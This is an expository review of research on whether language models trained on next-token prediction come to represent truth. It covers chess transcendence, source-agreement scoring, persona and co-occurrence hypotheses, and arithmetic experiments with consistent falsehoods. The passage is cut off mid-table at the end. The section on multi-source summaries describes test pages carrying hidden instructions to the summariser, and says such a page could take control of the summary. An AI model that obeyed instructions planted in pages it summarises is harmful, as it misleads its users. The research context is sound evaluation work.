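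Mathematics provides more help because most of its questions have many possible answers. People who multiply 17 by 24 correctly all get 408, while those who make careless mistakes get different wrong answers. If 408 were wrong, everyone who got it would have to have made the same mistake, and to have followed a consistent wrong rule in other calculations too. Experiments with coherent falsehood test how models learn when errors do follow a consistent rule. Once a model has learned to multiply, it can also check a source's new calculations without comparing them with anyone else's, which it cannot do for a date of birth.

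Text also records what happened when people acted on their beliefs. Travellers complain that they followed a timetable and missed the train, programmers post the error messages their code produced, and an accident report may show that engineers overestimated what a beam could carry. These reports can also be wrong, but they often draw on different information from the original claim, so they are less likely to share its errors. An accident report can therefore be the independent source that was missing from the copying example.

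### Does a predictor have to exceed its sources?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training pushes a model beyond what its sources know, because a text can be much harder to predict than to write. A web page might list products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor each product to predict what comes next. Researchers report the results they measured, but to predict those results a model would need to know how the experiment would turn out. Even human error can be hard to predict, because one has to know which mistake a person will make.

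One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* rejected the post's claim that predicting text is a harder task than being human. The commenter argued that brains also predict what their senses will register, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting text perfectly. Another saw no reason to think that networks of realistic size could predict well enough for the examples to matter. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering people who think imitation cannot make a model smarter than the text it imitates. Neither objection refutes this narrower point, because training continues to reward better predictions after a model reaches human ability, although this doesn't show how far any particular network will get.

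As an argument about truth, it applies only where the facts affect the text. Suppose that every surviving account of a medieval battle goes back to one chronicler, who invented the number of dead, and that nobody has found a grave or a muster roll. The best prediction for the next account is the chronicler's number. Knowing the real number would not lower the loss at all. More generally, if *K* is everything else a model knows, the most that it can save on average by knowing a fact is

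H(text | *K*) − H(text | *K*, fact),

where H is the loss of the best possible predictor, in total bits. If what people write depends only on what they believe, and the model already knows their beliefs, the two terms are equal and the fact is worth nothing.

A results section is different because the experiment connects the fact to the text. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives good support to the idea that training rewards a model for knowing things that people measure or act on and then write about, but it doesn't extend to claims whose consequences never reach the text. Many disputed claims fall somewhere in between. The effects of a diet, for instance, may take decades to appear and then leave only faint traces in what people write, so knowing them could improve the model's predictions only slightly.

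### Chess players whose errors cancel out

In chess, a model did outperform its sources. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The text contained the moves and the result but no ratings. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against Stockfish.

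The first two networks reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone whose games they had learned from, but only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how a program picks moves from the model's probabilities. At 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model assigns it, and close to 0, it almost always picks the most probable move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a perfect predictor cannot beat its best source at a temperature of 1, because its play is an average of its sources' play. A low temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Suppose weak players find the right move in a certain position 40% of the time and make each of six blunders 10% of the time. The right move is then the most probable one, so a program that always chooses the most probable move plays the position perfectly, although every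 player it learned from usually gets it wrong.

Measurements from 100 games by the network trained on the weakest players fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. By Stockfish's estimate, the chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect such uneven gains if the lower temperature mainly prevented occasional blunders.

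The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player with extra mistakes. In positions that occurred often, moves varied less in this network's training games than in the other two sets. This is consistent with their explanation, but three data sets are too few to confirm it.

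The network could produce this result by representing only which move is most common, without representing which is best. If weak players all made the same mistake, the network would make it too, as GPT-3 did with the broken mirror. Also, the improvement came from how the researchers chose moves after training, while the network's predictions stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

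Averaging may not be the only way for a model to surpass its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call averaging "skill denoising" and distinguish it from skill selection, in which a model relies on different experts for different questions, and skill generalization, in which it combines what several experts know. They created simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the experts' data helped a model surpass them. Skill selection is closest to the reliability claim, because it requires a model to learn which experts are accurate on which subjects.

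### Scoring sources by informative agreement

If agreement can reveal reliability, engineers can build a system that compares sources directly instead of relying on a model to learn to do so. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) does this for search engines that summarise several web pages. The method divides the pages into two groups. A language model drafts a summary of one group and splits it into claims, then records whether each page in the other group supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim. The groups then swap roles, so that the system judges every page on claims that page didn't influence. The system uses these records to score the pages, removes those with low scores, and writes the final summary from the rest.

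A page's score depends on how often it takes the same position as other pages on the same claim, minus how often their positions match when they concern different claims. This subtraction penalises empty agreement. Two pages that contradict everything match perfectly on the same claim, but they match just as well on different claims, so their score is zero. If both pages take a position on every claim, the expected score for the pair is

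2π(1 − π) × η₁ × η₂.

Here π is the share of claims that are true, and η is how much more likely a page is to support a true claim than a false one. When half of the claims are true and a page is equally accurate on true and false ones, η equals *b* from the earlier example, and the score is half the correlation between the two pages.

Jiang and colleagues prove that an author who wants to be included maximises the expected score by honestly reporting what they found. As the number of claims grows, honest reporting does at least as well as any other strategy and strictly better than writing without checking the facts. With a suitable cut-off and enough claims, it also beats any strategy that misreports a substantial share of the claims. These guarantees only cover honesty, so an author who checked carefully but relied on misleading evidence could still get a high score for false claims.

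The proofs also assume that neither problem in the three-source example occurs. They require the pages' positions to be independent given whether a claim is true, which rules out copying. They also require the other pages to be informative on average, which settles which side is true. The method gives the three sources, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, expected scores of 0.16, 0.15 and 0.07, which is the right order. If source 3 copies source 2, the best source scores 0.24 and the other two score 0.37 each.

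The researchers tested the method on about 2,400 questions. For each one, a language model wrote four accurate pages, one correct but very short page, one plausible but false page, and one false page with hidden instructions to the summariser. The table shows the percentage of final summaries that gave the right answer on each of the two sets of questions.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
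|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1 | 15.6 |
| Summary with an instruction to use only majority claims | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Summary of claims that most pages support | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Summary after removing pages with low scores | 72.3 | 77.1 |

Some of the improvement probably comes from removing the page with hidden instructions, which could otherwise have controlled the summary. The test also favoured the method, because the four accurate pages agreed only as paraphrases of the same correct reference answer.

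Jiang and colleagues also added four pages that contradicted every claim. Scoring by majority support then ranked the page with hidden instructions above the truthful ones, while their method scored the four new pages near zero and kept the right order. Four pages that told the same false story would be a harder test, because they would all support some claims and contradict the same others, and their method would treat this as informative agreement.

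## How a network could come to represent truth without labels

Agreement between sources is evidence of which ones are accurate, but a network could use that evidence without forming a general representation of truth. It might store each fact and each speaker separately, with no pattern in its activations common to true statements. Researchers have proposed two ways next-token prediction could produce such a pattern, one based on similarities between truthful speakers and the other on the tendency of false statements to appear together.

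### Linking sources that are right about different things

Joshi and colleagues assume that no source in the training text is right about everything. A health agency may be accurate on vaccines and an observatory accurate on orbits, and a model can predict the text of each without connecting the two. To represent truth in general, the model would have to connect them. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it does so through features the sources share, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call a group of sources with shared features a persona.

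This adds a level to the mixture of sources from the knuckle example:

P(text) = Σ_λ P(λ) Σₛ P(*s* | λ) P(text | *s*).

Here λ is a persona and *s* is a source that belongs to it. The extra level helps a model fill gaps in its training text. If that text contains the observatory's pages on orbits but nothing by it on vaccines, the model can still predict that the observatory would write about vaccines much as the health agency does.

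The hypothesis is that models infer the persona from the text so far, represent it in their activations and write accordingly. It also includes the claim that the truthful sources in the training text share features, without which models could not do this.

### Evidence from TruthfulQA

To test whether models infer a persona, Joshi and colleagues recorded Alpaca's activations as it processed TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. A second model labelled each of Alpaca's answers as truthful or untruthful. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the label from the activations on the question alone. At the best layer, the probes' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that reflects both false alarms and missed cases, averaged about 65% over 20 random splits of the questions. If 39% of Alpaca's answers are truthful, random guesses in the same proportion would score about 52%.

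Before Alpaca had written any of an answer, its activations therefore held some information about whether the answer would be true. But the wording of many of these questions suggests a misconception. For example, someone who asks what happens if you smash a mirror probably has the superstition in mind. Joshi and colleagues think the probe most likely detects the style of the question or a false assumption in it, which would support the speaker claim but not the truth claim. The topic of the question doesn't fully explain the result, since the probe did better than guessing in five of the six largest categories.

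The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions, once with truthful answers and once with untruthful ones, and tested it on the remaining 164. The facts in the training questions were of little use on the test. Knowing that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, does not help a model judge whether one day's weather reflects the climate. For comparison, they fine-tuned Alpaca on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two collections of ordinary questions. The last column of the table covers 83 questions about a different set of misconceptions, taken from BIG-bench, a collection of tests.

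| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, judge model (% truthful) | TruthfulQA, human judges (% truthful) | BIG-bench, human judges (% truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The improvement persisted when Joshi and colleagues left a whole category of questions, such as conspiracies or superstitions, out of the fine-tuning data and tested the model on that category. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the data worked as well as fine-tuning on four-fifths. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning mostly selects a truthful persona that the model already has, since a model learning truthfulness from scratch should need more examples.

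However, Alpaca may have improved on TruthfulQA simply by learning to contradict the question more often. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. They included the BIG-bench questions to guard against such tricks. Truthful fine-tuning raised the BIG-bench score by only five points, with a margin of error of about ten on each score, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it by 24. The evidence that untruthfulness carries over to other questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

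These experiments also don't show where a persona would have come from, because Alpaca had been instruction-tuned. Repeating both experiments on its base model would help separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of next-token prediction.

### An arithmetic laboratory

Joshi and colleagues avoided this problem in their other experiments by training small transformers from scratch on text they generated. Each line names a speaker and gives an equation, as in "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Every operator has two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, in which case "3 op 2" equals either 5 or 1. The researchers randomly chose one meaning of each operator as the true one. A speaker who is truthful on an operator uses its true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful speaker does so at most 20% of the time.

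In one experiment, four speakers used between 8 and 20 operators. One version of the text had a truthful group, with speakers A and B truthful on every operator and C and D untruthful on every operator. In the other version, each speaker was truthful on a different set of operators. The researchers trained a probe on half of the operators to predict, from the activations at the equals sign, whether the network was about to give the true answer. They then tested the probe on the other half.

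The probe did better when there was a truthful group, whatever the number of operators. Without one, its scores varied widely from run to run. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a network can separate true from false only if its sources form such groups. But every line begins with the speaker's name, so when there is a truthful group, a probe can predict correctly on any operator just by distinguishing A and B from C and D. Without such a group, the speaker's name doesn't help the probe with an operator it has not seen. The probe's scores would therefore differ between the two versions even if the network represented nothing about truth beyond who was speaking.

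A further experiment tested what the network itself would predict about a speaker on a new subject. Speakers A, B and C used all four operators. D, E, F and G used the first three, so the network never saw how these speakers would use the fourth. G was truthful on all three operators and D on none, with E and F in between. As before, the text had two versions. In one, A and B were always truthful and C never was. In the other, A, B and C were each truthful on two of the four operators, with little overlap.

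When the text contained a truthful group, the network gave the unseen operator's true answer a high probability for G and a low probability for D. This result was fairly consistent over ten repetitions with different operator definitions. Without a truthful group there was no clear pattern, and the network tended to predict false answers even for G. Joshi and colleagues attribute these false answers to G's record, which most resembled that of a speaker who was untruthful on the last operator.

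This is good evidence that a network can use a speaker's record on some subjects to predict what the speaker will say on another. It is not evidence that the network represents truth. The network learned which speakers agree with one another, but nothing in the text corresponds to the researchers' choice of which meanings to call true. If they had swapped the labels for every operator, the network would have trained on the same lines, and A and B would have counted as an untruthful group. Methods based on agreement have two solutions because true and false can be exchanged in the same way.

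The laboratory setup also leaves out the situation that motivated the hypothesis. Its truthful speakers are reliable on everything, except in the version where the network fails. In that version, speakers are right about different things but share no style or other feature that could connect them. A closer test would give these specialists a shared feature and check whether the network links them. The experiment with volume numbers came closer, but all of its invented publications reported the same five kinds of fact.

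### Both answers for every speaker

Joshi and colleagues also asked whether the network computes only the answer a given speaker would write, or computes both the true and the false answer and then selects one. They trained one probe to find the true answer in the activations at the equals sign and another to find the false answer, and tested both on the operator that D, E, F and G had never used. Each probe had to predict the first digit at which the two answers differ. They also used control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation, which would succeed if the network represented the answers to every operation or if the probes did the arithmetic themselves.

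| Speaker | True answer (%) | Control (%) | False answer (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, untruthful | 92.7 | 47.8 | 96.4 | 24.6 |
| E | 91.9 | 45.4 | 94.7 | 25.0 |
| F | 97.8 | 45.3 | 90.8 | 25.0 |
| G, truthful | 100.0 | 46.3 | 79.3 | 23.9 |

The probes found both answers in the network for every speaker. The network had evidently learned both meanings of the operator from A, B and C. It seems to have computed both results and then selected the one that fit the speaker, though the probes alone cannot confirm the selection.

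If large models work the same way, a model may hold the correct answer while it repeats a superstition. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this could explain why fine-tuning makes models more truthful so easily, since it would only have to change which answer the model selects. But the network could do everything described here with two lists of answers and a record of which speakers use which list, without representing which answers are true. The researchers also designed the two meanings to be equally hard to compute, whereas in real text the truth may be easier or harder to work out than the popular mistake.

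### Truth as something neighbouring statements share

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which states that true statements in ordinary text tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model could then predict the second claim better if it represented the first as false. This mechanism doesn't require a group of named speakers or a common style.

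The study uses sequences of four tokens, *x y x′ y′*. The first two are a subject and an attribute, such as "the capital of France" and "Paris". The last two are another subject and attribute, such as "Churchill's nationality" and "British". Every subject has one correct attribute, *g*(*x*). With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the data generator picks both at random from the list of all attributes. The sequence counts as true (*T* = 1) in the first case and false (*T* = 0) in the second.

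Suppose a network has memorised the correct attributes. If the first attribute is wrong, the sequence must be false. If it is right, Bayes' rule gives

P(*T* = 1 | *y* = *g*(*x*)) = ρ ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*),

where *K* is the number of attributes. With 512 attributes and half of the sequences true, this is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/512) = 0.998. One statement is enough to settle almost completely whether the next one will be true, because a random attribute is very seldom the right one.

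Suppose ρ = 0.99. A network that ignores *T* always gives the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.99, so its loss is 0.014 bits when that attribute appears. It gives each wrong attribute a probability of only 0.01/512, so its loss on a false sequence is usually 15.6 bits. A network that uses *T* has no loss on true sequences and a loss of 9 bits on false ones, where all 512 attributes are equally likely. Using *T* therefore reduces the loss by 0.014 bits on the 99% of sequences that are true and by about 6.6 bits on the 1% that are false, an average of 0.08 bits per sequence.

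As the number of attributes grows, the average saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

saving → −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

| Share of true sequences, ρ | Probability that the sequence is true after a correct first attribute (512 attributes) | Limit of the saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.9995 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.9998 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.99998 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.999998 | 0.01 |

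The saving is largest when true and false sequences are equally common, and it is zero when all of them are true. The calculation again uses a mixture of two sources, one that always gives the correct attribute and one that picks at random. Unlike in the knuckle example, the network cannot use spelling or vocabulary as evidence about the source, so it has to compare a statement with what it has memorised.

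### How cancellation and normalisation separate true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues found a mechanism for this comparison that is simple enough to follow by hand. Their smallest network has one attention layer, which averages information from all the tokens so far. Each subject and each attribute has its own coordinate in the network's activations, and the network uses another set of coordinates to predict the next token.

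After training, the subject "France" raises the prediction "Paris" and lowers the coordinate for "France". The attribute "Paris" has the opposite effects: it lowers the prediction "Paris" and raises the coordinate for "France", the subject it belongs to. In general, the two tokens together contribute

−α₁*e*(*x*) + α₂*e*(*g*⁻¹(*y*)) + β₁*u*(*g*(*x*)) − β₂*u*(*y*).

In this expression, *e* stands for a subject's coordinate, *u* for a prediction's coordinate and *g*⁻¹(*y*) for the subject whose correct attribute is *y*. The α's and β's are positive numbers that the network learns. If the statement is "France, Paris", the two *e* terms act on the same coordinate with opposite signs, and so do the two *u* terms. Each pair cancels at least partly, and both cancel fully if α₁ = α₂ and β₁ = β₂. If the statement is "France, Rome", nothing cancels, and the activations still contain terms for France,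 Italy, Paris and Rome.

Cancellation makes the activation vectors of true statements shorter, but the difference in length alone doesn't let a linear probe separate them from false ones. Consider two true statements, "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome", and two false ones, "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Each word contributes the same amount wherever it appears, so the activations of the true pair and the false pair add up to the same total. A linear probe scores activations by a weighted sum, so its scores for the two pairs also have the same total. It therefore cannot score both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it.

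Normalisation, a standard step in transformers, removes the obstacle by dividing the activations by their length. Suppose all four learned numbers equal 1. At the attribute, the network's activations also include two coordinates with the value 1, one for the current word and one for its position. For a true statement, the length is √2, or 1.41. For a false one, averaging over two tokens leaves four traces of size ½, so the length is √(2 + 4 × ¼) = 1.73. After the division, the position coordinate is 0.71 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones, so a probe can separate all the true statements from the false ones with a threshold between those values. Researchers call a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones a truth direction.

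The same division affects the network's next prediction. After a true statement, it raises the score of the correct second attribute relative to the others, so the network becomes more confident in its memorised fact. After a false statement, the correct attributes of the first and second subjects end up with equal scores, so the prediction is much less certain.

This kind of truth direction represents whether a statement matches the attribute the network would have predicted. It is tied more closely to the statement than the persona in the arithmetic laboratory is, because the network computes it from the claim itself and needs no information about who made it. However, it cannot be more accurate than the network's memory.

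### Memorisation first, separation later

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that three large training steps are enough to produce this structure in a simplified version of the network. They then trained ordinary one-layer networks in which all the weights could change, including those for attention and word representations. The data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the sequences were true.

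These networks learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, they had memorised the facts. They gave the memorised second attribute a probability close to 1 even in false sequences, where it was almost always wrong, and a linear probe could not yet separate true sequences from false ones. After about 7,500 batches, the probe abruptly began to separate them. At around the same time, the networks began to lower the probability of the memorised attribute in false sequences. As in the simpler network, the probe succeeded only on activations taken after normalisation.

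The order makes sense, since a network has to memorise the facts before it can compare statements with them. Memorisation can also reduce the loss on the second attribute far more, from 9 bits to about 0.17, while registering whether the first statement is true can only reduce it further to about 0.09. Separation took longer when a larger share of the sequences was true, but it still appeared when 99.9% were true. When every sequence was true, these networks learned to ignore the first statement, and no truth direction formed. One did form in the simplest network under that condition, because its attention was fixed and it could not ignore the first statement.

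### Tests on English sentences and larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where people work or which languages they speak. They made false versions by swapping the answer for another of the same kind, joined sentences in pairs that were both true or both false, and trained transformers with two, five or nine layers. The networks again first memorised the facts, then came to separate true from false linearly. By the end, a probe on the last layer could distinguish them almost perfectly. But each network was trained on a single kind of fact, so these results don't show that one truth direction would cover different subjects.

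The researchers used Llama 3 8B as their large model. When a true sentence about the languages people speak followed two false ones, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower than when it followed two true ones. They also computed the average difference between the model's activations on true and false sentences and added a multiple of it to the activations at one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

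The first result is what the hypothesis predicts, and the second suggests that the model uses the direction when it predicts text. But all the sentences were about the same kind of fact. A model that had learned only that this text gives wrong languages would behave the same way, without representing falsehood in general. Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim to have found their mechanism in Llama.

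The evidence most relevant to next-token prediction comes from a preliminary analysis of Pythia 6.9B, a base model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The researchers had each copy complete a CounterFact statement that followed other CounterFact statements, which were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how well a probe distinguished true contexts from false ones, and how much more uncertain the model was after a false context.

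| Training step | Correct completions (%) | Probe score (0.5 is chance) | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 72.7 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82.2 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

All three measures rose during training. The probe and uncertainty measures lagged somewhat behind memorisation, but without the sharp break seen in the small networks. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a large model keeps encountering new facts. They also found no sign that normalisation causes the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The table therefore supports the general idea that a base model comes to represent whether its context fits what it has memorised, but counts against the mechanism of cancellation and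 normalisation, at least in this model.

### Whether false statements cluster

The hypothesis assumes that false statements occur together in real text. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues cite MAVEN-FACT, a corpus of what they describe as news articles, in which annotators labelled each event mentioned. They keep only the events labelled as certain, which they call "certain-true" and "certain-false". About 2.1% of these are certain-false. The chance that two events from the same article are both certain-false is 0.09%, roughly double the 0.044% expected if the labels were independent. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that false assertions tend to cluster in the same articles.

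Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *MAVEN-FACT* that the label Ravfogel and colleagues read as "certain-false" means that, according to the text, an event certainly did not happen or will not happen. In one of their examples, a driver braked and reversed the engine but was unable to stop in time. The event "stop" gets this label because the driver didn't stop. The sentence that reports this may be true, so the labels don't mark false assertions.

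As instructed, the annotators judged each event from the text alone. If an article wrongly stated that a battle had taken place, they would have labelled the battle as certain to have happened. They would have labelled deaths "certain-false" if an article correctly stated that nobody had died. The corpus therefore contains no information about which of its statements are wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) assembled the texts for *MAVEN* from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about events, not from news articles. About a third of these articles cover military conflicts and a tenth cover hurricanes.

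The figures do show that an article that reports one event as not having happened is more likely to report another. Some subjects, such as a failed attack or a cancelled concert tour, make this likely. The annotation rules may also contribute. Under one rule, if an event certainly did not happen, annotators should give its preconditions the same label, so a single negative statement can produce several "certain-false" events. Even without correcting for these effects, the clustering is weak. After one certain-false event, the chance that another event from the same article has that label is about 4%, compared with 2% overall. In the four-token sequences, by contrast, the truth of one statement determines whether the next is true or random.

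This removes the corpus evidence for the hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Some clustering must occur if sources differ in reliability. In the railway example, the county archive is 90% accurate and the travel blog is 50% accurate. If each wrote half of the pages and their errors were otherwise independent, 30% of their statements would be false overall. After one false statement, the page probably comes from the blog, and the chance that the next statement is false rises to 43%. Knowing whether one statement is true then provides only about 0.03 bits of information about whether the next is true, compared with 0.88 bits if the two always matched. A longer page would provide more. Measuring how strong the effect is in real training text would require pages whose individual claims had been checked against outside evidence.

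### Frequent answers and random errors

The four-token sequences also make truth unusually easy to find. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the "true" attribute in their data is the frequent one. Even if only 10% of sequences were true, the correct attribute would follow its subject about 10% of the time, while each of the 511 wrong ones would follow it only about 0.2% of the time, because the errors are random and spread evenly.

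Many sources can repeat the same misconception. If most of the training text says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a network will memorise that answer, and a truth direction that tracks whether statements match the network's memory will mark the hospital leaflet's "No" as false. The network will then assign a lower probability to the rest of the leaflet matching what it has memorised, even though the leaflet is the better source.

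A more capable network might avoid this. If the leaflet's other statements matched well-established facts, the network could infer that the leaflet was reliable and give more weight to its statement about knuckles. It would then be using a source's record to correct its memory, as the reliability claim requires. Ravfogel and colleagues' networks didn't need to do this, because each sequence contained only two statements and the frequent attribute was always the correct one.

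Random errors are also convenient because a network cannot memorise them. In the four-token data, a false sequence gives no clue to which wrong attribute comes next, so the network can only become less certain about it. Claims about a faked moon landing or a flat Earth are much more predictable, because the people who make them repeat the same stories. A network could memorise such consistent falsehoods as a second set of answers alongside the true ones, and a direction that separated the two sets would not by itself show which one was true.

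## What models learn from text that contradicts itself

Konstantin Krestnikov's preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* compares how networks learn from random errors and from consistent falsehoods. He trained small networks on text containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematics problems. In the revised version, he withdraws several claims from the first.

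### Every problem solved twice

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, every wrong solution contains a random mistake. In the other, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*.

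The expression 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* simplifies to 2*x* + 15. A random slip in the last step might give 2*x* + 11, and a slip in another problem would look different. The false rule turns 3(2*x* + 5) into 6*x* + 5, so the answer becomes 2*x* + 5, and anyone who knows the rule can predict the wrong answer to every other problem of this type.

Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters on these texts, four times at each size, and measured the probability they gave each solution. Right and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format, so a preference for the right ones could not come from frequency or style.

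### Why a single comparison flatters the model

The usual test compares the right answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the model gives the right one a higher probability. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. If a problem has ten possible wrong answers, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. The right answer is then ten times as probable as any single wrong one, even though the wrong answers together are as probable as the right one.

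Krestnikov avoids this by adding up all the wrong answers:

share = P(right) ÷ (P(right) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ)).

In the example, the share is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the text scores 50% however many forms the errors take. The calculation requires a complete list of possible errors, which is available here because a program generated them, with an average of 12 wrong solutions per problem.

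### Random errors and a consistent false rule

The table gives the results in percent. The first three columns of results all concern random errors.

| Parameters | Share of the right solution, against all possible errors | Share against only the error in the text | Pairs in which the right solution wins | Share of the right solution, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
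| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

With random errors, the largest network assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right solution, nine points more than an even split. The two narrower measures overstate this advantage three- to fourfold. They also suggest that the smaller networks strongly prefer the right solution, although the full share of probability shows no preference at those sizes.

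Small networks predict poorly and give some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training, so the low shares at those sizes don't mean that they prefer errors. After training on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest network gave the right solution only 64.1%, while the largest gave it 99.7%. Poor prediction could also hide a slight preference for the truth. On a second corpus, in which no problem had contradictory solutions, the preference was already present at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

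With one false rule, the right solution had no advantage at any size. The shares, 43.5% to 48.8%, were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov used only problems whose two solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%, as one would expect from the symmetry between true and false.

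The 59.0% is harder to explain, because a perfect predictor of this text would give right and wrong solutions 50% each. The preference for correct solutions must therefore come from how the network learns, and it makes the predictions slightly worse, by about 0.02 bits per solution. Some of the preference may be an artefact, because the share ignores any probability outside the list of possible errors, and a network unsure which mistake comes next could easily assign some probability to errors not on the list.

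Networks trained with random errors also wrote correct solutions more often than those trained with a false rule. At the largest size, the rates were 52.8% and 35.5%. When errors are scattered, the right answer can be the most probable even if its probability is below half, as with the weak chess players' blunders.

Krestnikov tried the same contrast on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. When the substitutions were consistent, such as Japan for France and Tokyo for Paris throughout, the networks preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. The random substitutions had too many possible forms to list, so he draws no conclusion from them.

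### What Krestnikov withdrew, and an exception

The first version of the paper argued that networks tend to learn whichever set of answers has the shorter description, because prediction is a form of compression. Its main evidence came from adding more false rules. With one false rule per type of problem, the right solution won 47% of comparisons, and with two, applied at random, it won 79%. But the share was almost the same, at 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, so the increase in wins came entirely from dividing the wrong answers into two groups.

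A second experiment varied the length of a single false rule, which gave the answer to a multiplication as the right product plus an offset from a table. The table held between 1 and 64 offsets. If networks disfavoured long descriptions, a longer table should have helped the right answer. At 86 million parameters, as the table grew, the right answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared with only the one wrong answer in the text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with all the wrong answers the table allowed.

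Krestnikov therefore no longer claims that the preference for correct answers grows with the complexity of the false system. He has also withdrawn the claims that networks prefer coherent falsehoods to the truth and that networks of every size show the preference against random errors. Compression is still his motivation for the work, but he says none of the experiments tests whether it causes the results.

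The second experiment also produced an exception. When the table has only one offset, the false rule is perfectly consistent and gives one wrong answer per problem, about as long as the right one. The right solution still had an advantage at every network size, from 62.6% in the smallest to 55.6% in the largest. The false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Correct steps elsewhere in the text may count as evidence against such a rule, but Krestnikov did not test this and leaves the exception unresolved.

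Another result supports the same conclusion, though less reliably. When he added checks that linked one type of problem to another, the right solution won 70.9% of comparisons in the smallest networks, up from 47.2%. He measured only pairs here, so the improvement could again come from an increase in the number of possible errors. If the improvement is real, it fits the idea that a falsehood is easier to detect when it has consequences outside its own subject.

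### Wrong answers that a model can predict

Both withdrawn experiments changed how many wrong answers a problem could have. A third experiment kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changed only how one was chosen. In the most important version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add, a rule that a network could learn. In another version, the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem, and the networks never learned how.

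Krestnikov tested networks with a newer design and up to 3.08 billion parameters on new problems. The table shows the share of the right solution in percent. A model that reproduced the frequencies would score between 50 and 51.3.

| How the text picks its wrong answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
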